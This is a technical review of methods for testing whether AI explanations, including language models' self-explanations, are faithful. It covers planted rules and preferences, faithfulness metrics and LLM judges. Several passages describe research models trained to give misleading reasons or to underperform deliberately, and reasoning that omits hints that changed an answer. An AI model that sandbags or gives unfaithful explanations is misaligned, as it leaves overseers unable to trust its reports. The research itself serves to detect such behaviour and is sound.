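A test can't show whether an explanation helps if its inputs are too similar to the original. If every test applicant has an income between 33 and 37, the toy lender refuses them all, so a simulator that repeats the original answer is always right and no explanation can improve on it. Including cases with both outcomes avoids this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* balanced the correct answers in each set of similar records, although this did not guarantee that the models' answers would be balanced.

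If a new input differs too much from the original, the test depends on knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. The same paper borrows an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. If the next question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the simulator needs the model's estimate of the dollar bill's weight. In an experiment with Qwen3-32B, the normalized gain fell steadily as the researchers let records differ in up to one, then three, then five features.

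*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* keeps the explanations fixed and looks for the set of test questions on which they improve accuracy the most. This is a good way to find informative questions, but reporting the gain on those same questions would overstate how much the explanations help in general, so the final score should come from new questions.

With a white-box model, a program can instead choose inputs on which rival explanations disagree. Suppose the refused applicant with an income of 35 lives in the north. Three possible explanations, each read as the lender's whole rule, make these predictions about new applicants with a debt of 6:

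| New applicant | Lender's decision | "Income below 40" | "Income below 50" | "Lives in the north" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 30, north | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income 45, south | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Income 60, north | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The first applicant doesn't help distinguish the explanations, and the other two rule out one rival each. If few real applicants have incomes between 40 and 50, an explanation with the wrong threshold would score almost as well as the correct one on a random sample. A program can generate many rivals by moving each threshold in the correct rule or replacing one feature with another, then search for inputs on which their predictions differ from the correct rule's.

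Background knowledge is still a problem if the correct rule is obvious. A simulator can guess that a lender refuses low incomes, and so can an explainer that never examined the lender. Random rules prevent such guesses. If a lender refuses only debts between 3 and 7, the simulator has to rely on the explanation. The exceptions in *FIND* work the same way, since nobody would guess that a function for looking up capitals fails for South American countries. *Pando* also plants arbitrary rules, and it splits the simulator's job between a component that extracts the rule and one that applies it.

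Even when the rules are random, an explainer can pass on answers instead of reasons. An explanation that listed the lender's decisions on hundreds of applicants would help a simulator a great deal without stating any rule. Keeping the test inputs secret prevents the explainer from listing exactly the cases being tested, and a length limit prevents it from covering most of the possible cases. Doda and colleagues similarly tested the descriptions on separate data and told the language models not to mention specific cases, although they gave privacy as the reason.

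## Language models trained to follow a known rule

Like any decision tree or linear model, the toy lender turns an application into a decision but cannot write sentences, so a separate explainer has to describe what it did. The original white-box check therefore cannot test self-explanations, in which a language model gives reasons for its own answers. Any model that can write such reasons is a large neural network, and nobody can determine its reasoning from its parameters.

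Researchers get around this by training a language model on many decisions that follow a rule they chose, confirming on new cases that the model has learned it, and then comparing the model's explanations with the rule. To teach a model the toy lending rule, a tester would use thousands of applications marked "approve" or "refuse" and never mention the limits of 40 and 10. If the trained model refused the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 6 and wrote "your debt is too high", the tester would have good grounds for marking the explanation wrong.

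In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built text-classification tasks from simple rules and asked models that had learned the tasks to state the rules. GPT-3 failed completely on seven of the ten rules tested, even after training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better. Both models are now out of date, and later studies have asked for more detailed explanations.

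### Planting random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted numerical preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024:

1. They invented 100 choice settings, each with its own character. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each setting differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.
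2. They worked out which option each character would prefer in 50 pairs and trained the models on the resulting 5,000 choices. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
3. They had the trained models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. They did this ten times per character and averaged the replies.

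Suppose Macbeth's weights include 60 for floor area and −100 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in those attributes. The rule rescales each attribute so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. A condo with a floor area of 0.8 and a ceiling height of 0.9 scores 48 − 90 = −42. A smaller condo with a lower ceiling, at 0.3 and 0.4, scores 18 − 40 = −22, so Macbeth prefers it. Few people would guess this preference. The researchers used random weights so that a model could not report them accurately by describing what buyers usually want.

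The correlations were as follows, where "learned weights" are the ones estimated from the models' own choices:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original, untrained models and learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

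The first row shows that the planting worked fairly well. Common sense can't be the main explanation for the second row, because the original models had the same general knowledge, yet the last row shows that their reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights.

The researchers scored the reports against the learned weights because training did not instill the planted weights exactly. Suppose they plant a weight of −100 for ceiling height, but some of the model's original preference for high ceilings survives and its choices reflect a weight of −40. A report of −40 is then faithful, but scoring it against the planted weight would count it as a large error.

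For the second round of training, however, Plunkett and colleagues used the planted weights as the correct answers. The gaps between planted and learned weights probably reflect common sense, such as a general preference for larger condos. If they had trained the models on the learned weights, the models might have improved just by learning to report those gaps. To avoid this, they accepted slightly inaccurate training examples. They trained each model on reports for 50 characters, tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

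Doubling every reported weight leaves the correlation unchanged, which is appropriate because it would not change any choice. Adding 30 to every reported weight also leaves the correlation unchanged, even though it would turn a mild dislike of −20 into a mild liking of 10. A program could catch that error by using the reported weights to predict the model's choices. The learned weights are only estimates from 50 choices per character, so even a perfectly accurate report would probably score below 1.

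Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences that they had not trained into the models. They introduced 100 new characters with new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and estimated the weights that the models used. Training on accurate reports about the original characters also improved the models' reports about the new ones, raising the correlation between reported and estimated weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But these weights were not random, and an outsider could probably guess some of them, so the result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

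### Learning the rule before being able to report it

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models. Models of all five sizes learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about 0.9 between planted and learned weights. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new weights accurately without being trained on reports. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

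They then trained the largest model again with better settings and compared two points in that training run:

| Training steps | Planted and learned weights | Reported and learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A tester who stopped after 1,000 steps would conclude that the model could not describe its preferences, even though it had already learned most of them. Longer training did not always help. In 15 training runs on two sizes of Gemma-4, Google's family of open models, every run that produced good choices led to either very accurate or poor reports, and only the larger size ever produced accurate ones.

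Qwen3-14B's reports were poor when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Letting the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it replied prevented most of the early drop in accuracy.

These results show a complication that the original white-box check does not have. LIME is the same program whether the tester applies it to a decision tree or a linear model. When a model explains its own decisions, however, planting a rule also changes the explainer. A low score may mean that the model cannot explain itself, or that the training used to plant the rule taught it new decisions without enabling it to describe them. A tester should plant the same rule in several ways before concluding that the model cannot explain itself.

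### Planting decision trees

*Pando* trains 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from 2024, each to follow one decision tree. Each copy makes one kind of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car or whether a request breaks a safety policy. The input has ten named fields, and the tree uses one to four of them. In a tree of depth 4, every path from the top to a leaf tests the same four fields, though possibly in a different order.

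The researchers trained a third of the models on decisions alone. Another third also learned to give a correct reason after each decision, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". The rest learned to make correct decisions but justify them with a second tree that used entirely different fields. The training examples described each case in about 1,000 wordings, and the tests used a wording the models had not seen.

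The experiment was mainly designed to test whether tools that inspect a network's internals help people predict its behaviour. It also measured how much the models' own explanations helped. One language model, the extractor, received ten inputs with the planted model's decisions and the beginnings of its explanations, and wrote a general rule. A second, the applier, used that rule to predict the planted model's decisions on 90 other inputs. In the baseline, the extractor received only the ten inputs and the decisions.

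*Pando* also reports field F1, which measures whether the extracted rule names the right fields. It combines precision, *P*, and recall, *R*:

field F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

If the tree uses oversight, logging and risk, and the extracted rule mentions only logging and risk, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and field F1 is 0.8. The averages for the three groups of models were:

| Explanations in training | Prediction accuracy with explanations | Without | Field F1 with explanations | Without |
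|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8% | 73.0% | 80.5% | 60.1% |
| None | 76.4% | 75.0% | 65.7% | 61.6% |
| Misleading | 73.1% | 75.0% | 56.2% | 64.2% |

The baselines differ because each group has its own models and random trees, so each result should be compared with the baseline in the same row. Correct explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 points, and misleading ones lowered it by 1.9. The 1.9-point drop is small compared with the uncertainty of about two points in each figure. The ten real decisions the extractor also had probably limited the effect of the misleading explanations. But those explanations still influenced its rules, which named irrelevant fields from them 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

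Prediction accuracy is therefore a weak test of these explanations. The misleading explanations the models had learned to give named only wrong fields, yet they barely lowered the applier's accuracy. A program that directly compared the fields in each explanation with those in the planted tree would give these misleading explanations a score of zero.

Even perfectly faithful explanations would not have produced perfect predictions. Each explanation covers only the branch that one input followed, and a tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten explanations leave at least six leaves undescribed. The researchers also cut off each explanation after ten tokens (words or parts of words), which is probably too short to state four conditions.

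The program that computes field F1 searches the extracted rule for field names and common alternatives, such as "hp" for horsepower. It skips bracketed remarks that list ignored fields, so "(ignore colour)" does not count as a mention of colour. It does not check thresholds or directions, so "approve if risk is above 70" would score the same as "approve if risk is below 20". A stricter score could check thresholds and directions against the planted tree, as long as a program can extract the conditions from the text.

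### Correct explanations of the wrong answers

A model can describe a planted rule correctly without following it. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained five open language models to imitate three simple classifiers: a logistic regression with eight inputs, a random decision tree of depth 7, and a hand-written decision tree for approving mortgages, whose explanations were in ordinary sentences.

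The models learned to respond to "ANSWER" with the classification alone and to "EXPLAIN" with each step of the calculation and the resulting classification. The researchers issued the two commands separately, so the model did not have access to its answer when it wrote its explanation. In another version of the experiment, the model first wrote a short code that recorded the result of each step and the final class, and this code was available to it for both commands.

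For the depth-7 tree, the ranges across the five models were:

| Did the model write the code first? | Correct answers | Explanations ending in the correct class | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 45% to 52% | 98% to 100% | 44% to 51% |
| Yes | 72% to 88% | 72% to 88% | 100% |

Without the code, the models' answers were no better than guesses, but their explanations nearly always led to the right class. To answer immediately, a model had to make seven comparisons without writing anything down, whereas in an explanation it could work through them one by one. The explanation was therefore a second, better attempt at the problem, and it would have passed a comparison with the planted tree despite describing almost nothing about how the model reached its answer.

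With the code, the explanations described the tree less well but matched the answers much better. The same effect was milder on the mortgage task, where agreement rose from between 82% and 88% to 100% and the answers also became more accurate. These results from Cahlik and colleagues are another reason to check what the model learned before scoring its explanations.

Their main score uses only the final class, so an explanation with two errors that cancel out could still count as correct. For one model, Llama 3 8B, they also compared the individual steps on the depth-7 tree. Accuracy fell from 99.5% at the first step to 74.5% at the seventh, and the explanations repeated every step of the code, including the mistakes. When the researchers randomly changed entries in the code, almost all the changes carried over into the answers and explanations.

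This is good evidence that both outputs depend on the code, but it does not show that the answer depends on every step. The last entry in the code is the final class, so the model could answer by copying that entry and ignoring the rest. In that case, an explanation that went through all seven steps would at best describe how the model wrote the code. A tester could check this by changing the earlier steps, leaving the final class alone, and seeing whether the answer changes.

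### How far behaviour confirms the rule

*Pando* accepts a model only if it follows its tree on more than 95% of 2,000 new inputs. Roughly nine in ten models passed, and the researchers retrained the rest. The standard is fairly strict for these trees because their branches are balanced. Each of the 16 leaves in a tree of depth 4 covers about 6% of inputs, so a model that got an entire leaf wrong would usually fail.

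The check is less sensitive to small errors in a threshold. Suppose the tree tests whether a risk score between 0 and 100 is above 50, but the model has learned to switch at 54. The model and the tree can disagree on only about 4% of inputs, so the model may pass. If the model then said its threshold was 54, a program that compared this explanation with the planted tree would mark it wrong even though it was faithful. For the final tests, *Pando* uses only inputs on which the model decides correctly. This removes the visible errors from the test but does not correct the model's threshold.

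Less balanced rules need more careful checking. If only 4% of applicants have enough income but too much debt, a model could ignore debt and still match the toy lending rule 96% of the time. The tester should generate extra applicants on both sides of each threshold and report the results for each branch. Replacing the planted thresholds with measured ones would also help, much as Plunkett and colleagues replaced planted weights with learned ones.

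Putting the rule in the prompt takes less compute than training a model to follow it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does this with instructions such as classifying a medical note as urgent if it contains the word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed such rules 85% to 96% of the time overall. One much smaller model almost never did, although it was the best on another of the study's benchmarks. Some larger models also had trouble when a rule required two code words together. One of them followed this kind of rule 100% of the time in one setting and 48% in another, so a model with a high overall average can still often ignore a particular rule.

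A rule in the prompt is easy to change, but the model can quote it without having used it. *Pando* therefore trains its rules into the models' parameters, so an explainer has to recover the rule from the model's behaviour or internals.

### What the network does inside

As with other tests based on outputs, even perfect agreement would not show how the network computes its decisions. *Pando* does not claim that its models contain explicit decision trees. A tester can use the planted rule to score the explanation "oversight was low and risk was above 70", but not a claim about which condition the network evaluated first.

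Atkinson and colleagues looked inside their models for evidence that reports and decisions share a cause. They built 32 pairs of models in which both models made similar choices for the same character, but only one reported its weights accurately. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured the cosine similarity between the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

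They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect. This supports the idea that their reports draw on the same stored preferences as their choices. But the similarity scores overlap, so the method distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones. A model with an accurate report and a low similarity might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer by a separate route.

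In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe the study by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. But they point out that training may have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences. The model could then report the weights by recalling that description, without monitoring its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge this possibility.

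A recalled description can still be correct for the purposes of the white-box check, and a user who wants to know the model's preferences may not mind where it came from. But the description could stop matching the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues found such a mismatch after 1,000 steps, when the choices had changed but the reports did not yet reflect the change. A tester could retrain a model on different weights and measure how long its reports take to match them.

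Singh and colleagues also note that the weights are lasting traits. A report that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings describes how the model generally chooses for Macbeth, while "I chose this condo because of its low ceiling" explains one decision. The general report could be accurate even if the model made that choice for another reason. The planted-preference test has so far covered only general reports, but the learned weights could also be used to check explanations of individual choices. A program could multiply each weight by the difference between the two condos on that attribute to find which attribute contributed most.

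### Learning the format or the content

Some models cannot report a rule until they have had practice, but practice can also teach them what a good report looks like. In an extreme case, *Pando* trained some models to give false reasons in the same form as the faithful models' reasons, with named fields and thresholds. A model that gives correct reasons after training on correct reasons for the same rule may also only be repeating what it learned to write.

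Plunkett and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the models on characters whose weights had not appeared in the training reports. The format could still have helped, for example by showing that strange preferences were as common as sensible ones, which might have made a model more willing to report that Macbeth disliked high ceilings. To measure this, a tester could train a second copy on reports in the same format but with the weights shuffled between characters. Any improvement in that copy would come from the format, because the numbers would be wrong.

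*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used a simpler planted cause, a hint such as "Hint: A" added to multiple-choice questions. It trained models to predict whether the hint would change the answer, which a program can check by removing the hint. Earlier work found that models often failed to mention hints that changed their answers, and the paper concludes that models need explicit training to explain their decision rules faithfully. That conclusion is too strong for planted preferences, because before any training on reports, Plunkett and colleagues obtained moderately accurate reports and Atkinson and colleagues obtained very accurate ones.

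What a model learns in one format may not carry over to another. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still could not put the influential factors into words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one-word explanations and found that they also became more faithful when they could use several words. When the researchers separated the results by number of words, however, the improvement was consistent only for explanations that listed important words, not for those that removed or edited words.

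The explanation formats that are easiest to score automatically are the least like ordinary explanations. Plunkett and colleagues asked for five attribute names and five numbers, so a program could read the replies without interpreting any sentences. A model that scores well on such lists may still give an unfaithful answer to "why did you choose this condo?". A tester could ask for both and use an extractor to check whether the sentences agree with the numbers.

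In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 682 models with planted behaviours from eight categories, including simple rules such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a small add-on that makes such models describe these behaviours in free sentences. On new models with similar behaviours, versions of the add-on for Qwen3 produced a correct description 38% of the time for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Without the add-on, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

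Occasionally, a model trained to show a behaviour never showed it in tests. The researchers kept these models because removing them made little difference to the results. A description of the intended behaviour would be false of these models. Such errors are acceptable in training data for an add-on, but they would spoil a test of faithfulness.

The add-on also often reported behaviours that a model did not have, usually ones from the add-on's own training. For example, it described deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from two models trained to underperform, but also in 16% of responses from models with other planted behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues found that false reports were especially common in the original model, which had no planted behaviour. A test that included only models with planted rules would miss many of these false reports, so the tester should also include models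 with no planted rule and count how often they claim to follow one.

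## Whether the automatic tests can themselves be trusted

An automatic check produces a score even when the score is meaningless. If an extractor takes the wrong information from a sentence or a metric measures the wrong thing, a faithful explainer can score badly and an unfaithful one can score well. To measure how often this happens, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

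### Diagnosticity

The usual measure is diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for feature attributions. The tester collects pairs of explanations of the same output, one faithful (*u*) and one unfaithful (*v*). The diagnosticity of a metric *F* is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score:

*D*(*F*) = (number of pairs with *F*(*u*) > *F*(*v*)) / (number of pairs)

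A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that scores explanations at random has 0.5, as long as it never gives two explanations the same score.

Chan and colleagues made unfaithful attributions by giving features random numbers. Random words would not pass for an explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, changed the models instead of the explanations. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited one copy of a language model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

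There were four tasks:

- Fact checking used questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogies asked the model to complete sentences such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One copy knew that Paris was the capital of France, while the other knew only that it was a French city.
- Object counting asked, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A copy that counted the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture would still answer two.
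- Multi-step reasoning used 200 questions that depend on several facts, with at least one fact changed.

In the main experiments, the edits were statements in the prompt, and the researchers wrote the explanations to match them. They tested seven metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from 2024. Simulatability measures how much an explanation improves a simulator's accuracy. An explanation fails Counterfactual Edits if adding a random word to the input changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Four metrics alter the reasoning that a model writes before answering: Early Answering cuts it short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes inserts errors, and Paraphrasing rewords it. The answer should stay the same after Paraphrasing and change after the other three. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those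 that contributed to the explanation.

Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma:

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CC-SHAP (explanation after answer) | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 |
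| CC-SHAP (reasoning before answer) | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |
| Early Answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |

Most of these scores are near or below 0.5. Filler Tokens did well on fact checking with Qwen but much worse than chance with Gemma, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that a metric will work on another. Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric, with scores significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight cases. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step questions. Four of the metrics, tested on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, did not improve consistently with model size.

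The scores near zero are weaker evidence against these metrics than they appear. Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits can take only a few values, so they often give both explanations in a pair the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A metric that passed or failed each explanation by coin toss would score 0.25 rather than 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that continuous metrics did better than binary ones in every comparison. With Qwen on fact checking, the diagnosticity of Filler Tokens rose from 0.01 to 0.82 when it measured the change in the answer's probability instead of whether the answer changed. On multi-step questions it rose from 0.05 to 0.52, which is still about chance, so that improvement probably came from breaking ties. Counting each tie as half a success would make the comparison fairer.

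The explanation pairs can also be wrong. If an edit works, the edited model should predict the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but of fewer than half the analogy pairs, perhaps because the models had learned the real capitals too well. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.94 and 0.32 on analogies are therefore hard to interpret.

Human labels need checking as well. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that the documentation of one faithfulness benchmark misdescribed its four human label codes. The labels were sound, but anyone who relied on the documentation would have misread the data. The maintainers later corrected the documentation.

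### Testing metrics on a decision tree

A white-box model gives correct explanations without any editing. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees to test four metrics for attributions. They trained the trees to predict a number from the circles, squares and crosses in a picture, treating every pixel as a feature. For each picture, the reference explanation was the set of pixels that the tree tested on its path to a prediction, weighted by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training cases are at each point in the tree.

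They then scored these reference explanations with the metrics. Since the explanations came straight from the tree, they expected perfect results:

| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

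Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use. They partly blamed the method of altering pixels and measuring the effect on the output. The altered pictures can look unlike anything in the training data, especially when the background is textured.

The drop in the two faithfulness scores is a serious problem, but the expected scores are questionable. Region Perturbation averages how far the output falls as pixels disappear. If an output starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 immediately, the average fall is about 0.5, however good the explanation is. Infidelity uses the weights to predict changes in the output, but the weights are based on impurity, which describes how the tree sorted its training data, not how much the output will change. Some of the imperfect scores may therefore come from the choice of weights.

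Diagnosticity would avoid this problem because it doesn't require knowing what a perfect score would be. A tester could corrupt each reference explanation by moving some of its weight to pixels that the tree never tests, then count how often a metric scores the original higher than the corrupted version.

### When two metrics disagree and neither is wrong

Even metrics free of measurement error can disagree, because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight criteria into three groups. One group tests whether an attribution predicts changes in the output, another whether changing the named features changes the output, and the third whether the named features are enough to maintain it.

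They give an example of a credit model in which a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. An applicant with all four problems has 9.5 extra points. Suppose the lender can state only two reasons. A tester could replace the two named factors with those of an approved applicant, or keep them and replace the other two:

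| Reasons given | Fall in risk after replacing these two | Fall after replacing the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and credit enquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| High card balances and late payments | 7 | 6.5 |

The second notice scores better on the first measure, which rewards a large fall, while the first notice scores better on the second measure, which rewards a small one. Neither result is an error, because the model is completely transparent and the arithmetic is exact. The tester has to decide whether the notice is meant to show that these factors drove the risk up or that they would have been enough to keep it high.

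Diagnosticity cannot settle this choice, because someone has to decide which explanation in each pair counts as faithful. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a metric can measure something reliably without measuring the right thing.

### How well language models judge a stated reason

Tests of written explanations often use a language model as a judge. Some researchers have tested these judges by adding hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions that a model answers. When the model switches to the hinted answer, the judge has to decide whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

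Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automatic judges on the same 10,276 cases from 12 open models. A program that searched for set phrases counted 74.4% of the texts as faithful. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the texts in which the program found nothing, the figure rose to 82.6%. The third judge, Claude Sonnet 4, judged 69.7% faithful.

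The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The combined system accepted 97.3% of these texts and Claude 53.9%. The combined system alone accepted 883 texts, and Claude alone accepted two. Young attributes the gap to different standards, since the phrase search looks for any mention of the hint, while Claude was asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer. For example, "The professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself" mentions the hint but denies relying on it.

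Two judges with similar acceptance rates can still disagree on many individual cases. For another type of hint, the combined system accepted 80.6% of cases and Claude 77.7%, but they disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases, or 19%. They also ranked the 12 models differently. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful according to the combined system and seventh according to Claude. Without human labels, there is no way to tell from this study which judge was more accurate.

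*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) did compare judges with human labels. The judges had to decide whether a text said that the hint had influenced the answer. The small open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with people 80% of the time, but it recognised only 31% of the texts that acknowledged this influence. The figures imply that only about one text in six acknowledged it, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with people slightly more often. GPT-4o, an older and larger model, agreed with people 87% of the time and wrongly accepted only 1% of the texts, but its figures imply that it also missed most of the acknowledgements.

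Judges agree with people more on some questions than others. In *Acorn* (2024), GPT-4's ratings of 3,500 explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with majority human ratings. The correlation was 0.90 for ratings of which answer an explanation supported, but between 0.52 and 0.78 for most other qualities. None of these ratings measured faithfulness, and the models are now old. Young's newer results suggest that even better models will need an exact definition of what the judge should accept.

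### Measuring a judge's errors with a white-box model

A white-box model lets the tester produce large numbers of explanations with known labels, and so measure a judge's errors without asking people to label each text. The procedure could work as follows:

1. A program derives a true explanation for each output. For the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 6, this might be "income below 40".
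2. The program makes a false copy with a single error, such as the wrong feature, direction or threshold. It checks the copy against the model, because a changed statement can still be true. If the applicant also had a debt of 12, replacing "income too low" with "debt too high" would produce another correct reason.
3. A language model rewrites the true and false explanations in various styles, without being told which are true.
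4. The judge receives the rewritten texts and the model's rule in random order, and accepts or rejects each text.
5. The tester calculates how often the judge accepts true explanations and how often it accepts false ones.

The rewriting can change an explanation's meaning, for instance by turning "below 40" into "around 40". People should therefore check a sample, and the judge should be a different model from the one that rewrites. Repeating the judgements would show how much they vary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly argues that, for self-explanations, a single run is not definitive evidence because language models' outputs vary.

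Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true explanations and 20% of false ones. The tester then runs it on a new set of explanations, and it accepts 69%. If θ is the share that are really true, the expected pass rate is

0.69 = 0.90θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70

so 70% of the explanations are true. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from medical statistics. Here it changes the result by only one percentage point because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. For other explainers, the same judge would be further off:

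| Explanations that are true | Explanations the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% |

An uncorrected pass rate makes bad explainers look better and good ones look worse.

The corrected figure is still an estimate. If the error rates are measured on 100 true and 100 false calibration examples and the new set has 1,000 explanations, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a range of roughly 62% to 78% for the true share. They expect people to label the calibration examples, which limits how many there can be. With a white-box model, a program could generate 10,000 true and 10,000 false explanations. If the new set also had 10,000, the margin would shrink from about eight percentage points to 1.5.

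The correction is unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then small. The paper on hints reports a false acceptance rate of 11% for gpt-oss-20b in one place and 9% in another. If this judge accepted 15% of a new set, the corrected share would be 20% with the first figure and 27% with the second.

The errors in the calibration set also need to resemble the explainer's real errors. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of explanations with the wrong feature and 38% of those with the wrong threshold. A calibration set with equal numbers of each gives an average false-acceptance rate of 20%. If 70% of an explainer's statements are true and all its mistakes are wrong thresholds, the judge will accept about 74% of the statements, and the correction will raise this to 78%. The tester should therefore report each type of error separately.

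The same texts can be used to calculate diagnosticity. If the judge's decisions on the two explanations in a pair are independent, it will accept the true one and reject the false one in 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of pairs. It will tie, giving both the same verdict, in another 26%. Its diagnosticity is 0.72 if ties count as failures and 0.85 if each counts as half a success.

### Taking the result to an opaque model

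Error rates measured on a white-box model may not apply to explanations of an opaque one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the exam answers it marks. Fiedler summarises a judge by *J*, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and a useless one has 0. When Mistral Large marked biology answers, *J* was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the figures were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52.

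Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, as happened in one of Fiedler's tests. Something similar could happen with explainers. Suppose 60% of explainer A's statements are true and the judge errs on them at the rates measured earlier. It accepts 62%, which the correction turns back into 60%. Only 50% of explainer B's statements are true, but they are more persuasive, so the judge accepts 40% of the false ones. It accepts 65% of B's statements overall, which the correction turns into 64%, making B appear better than A.

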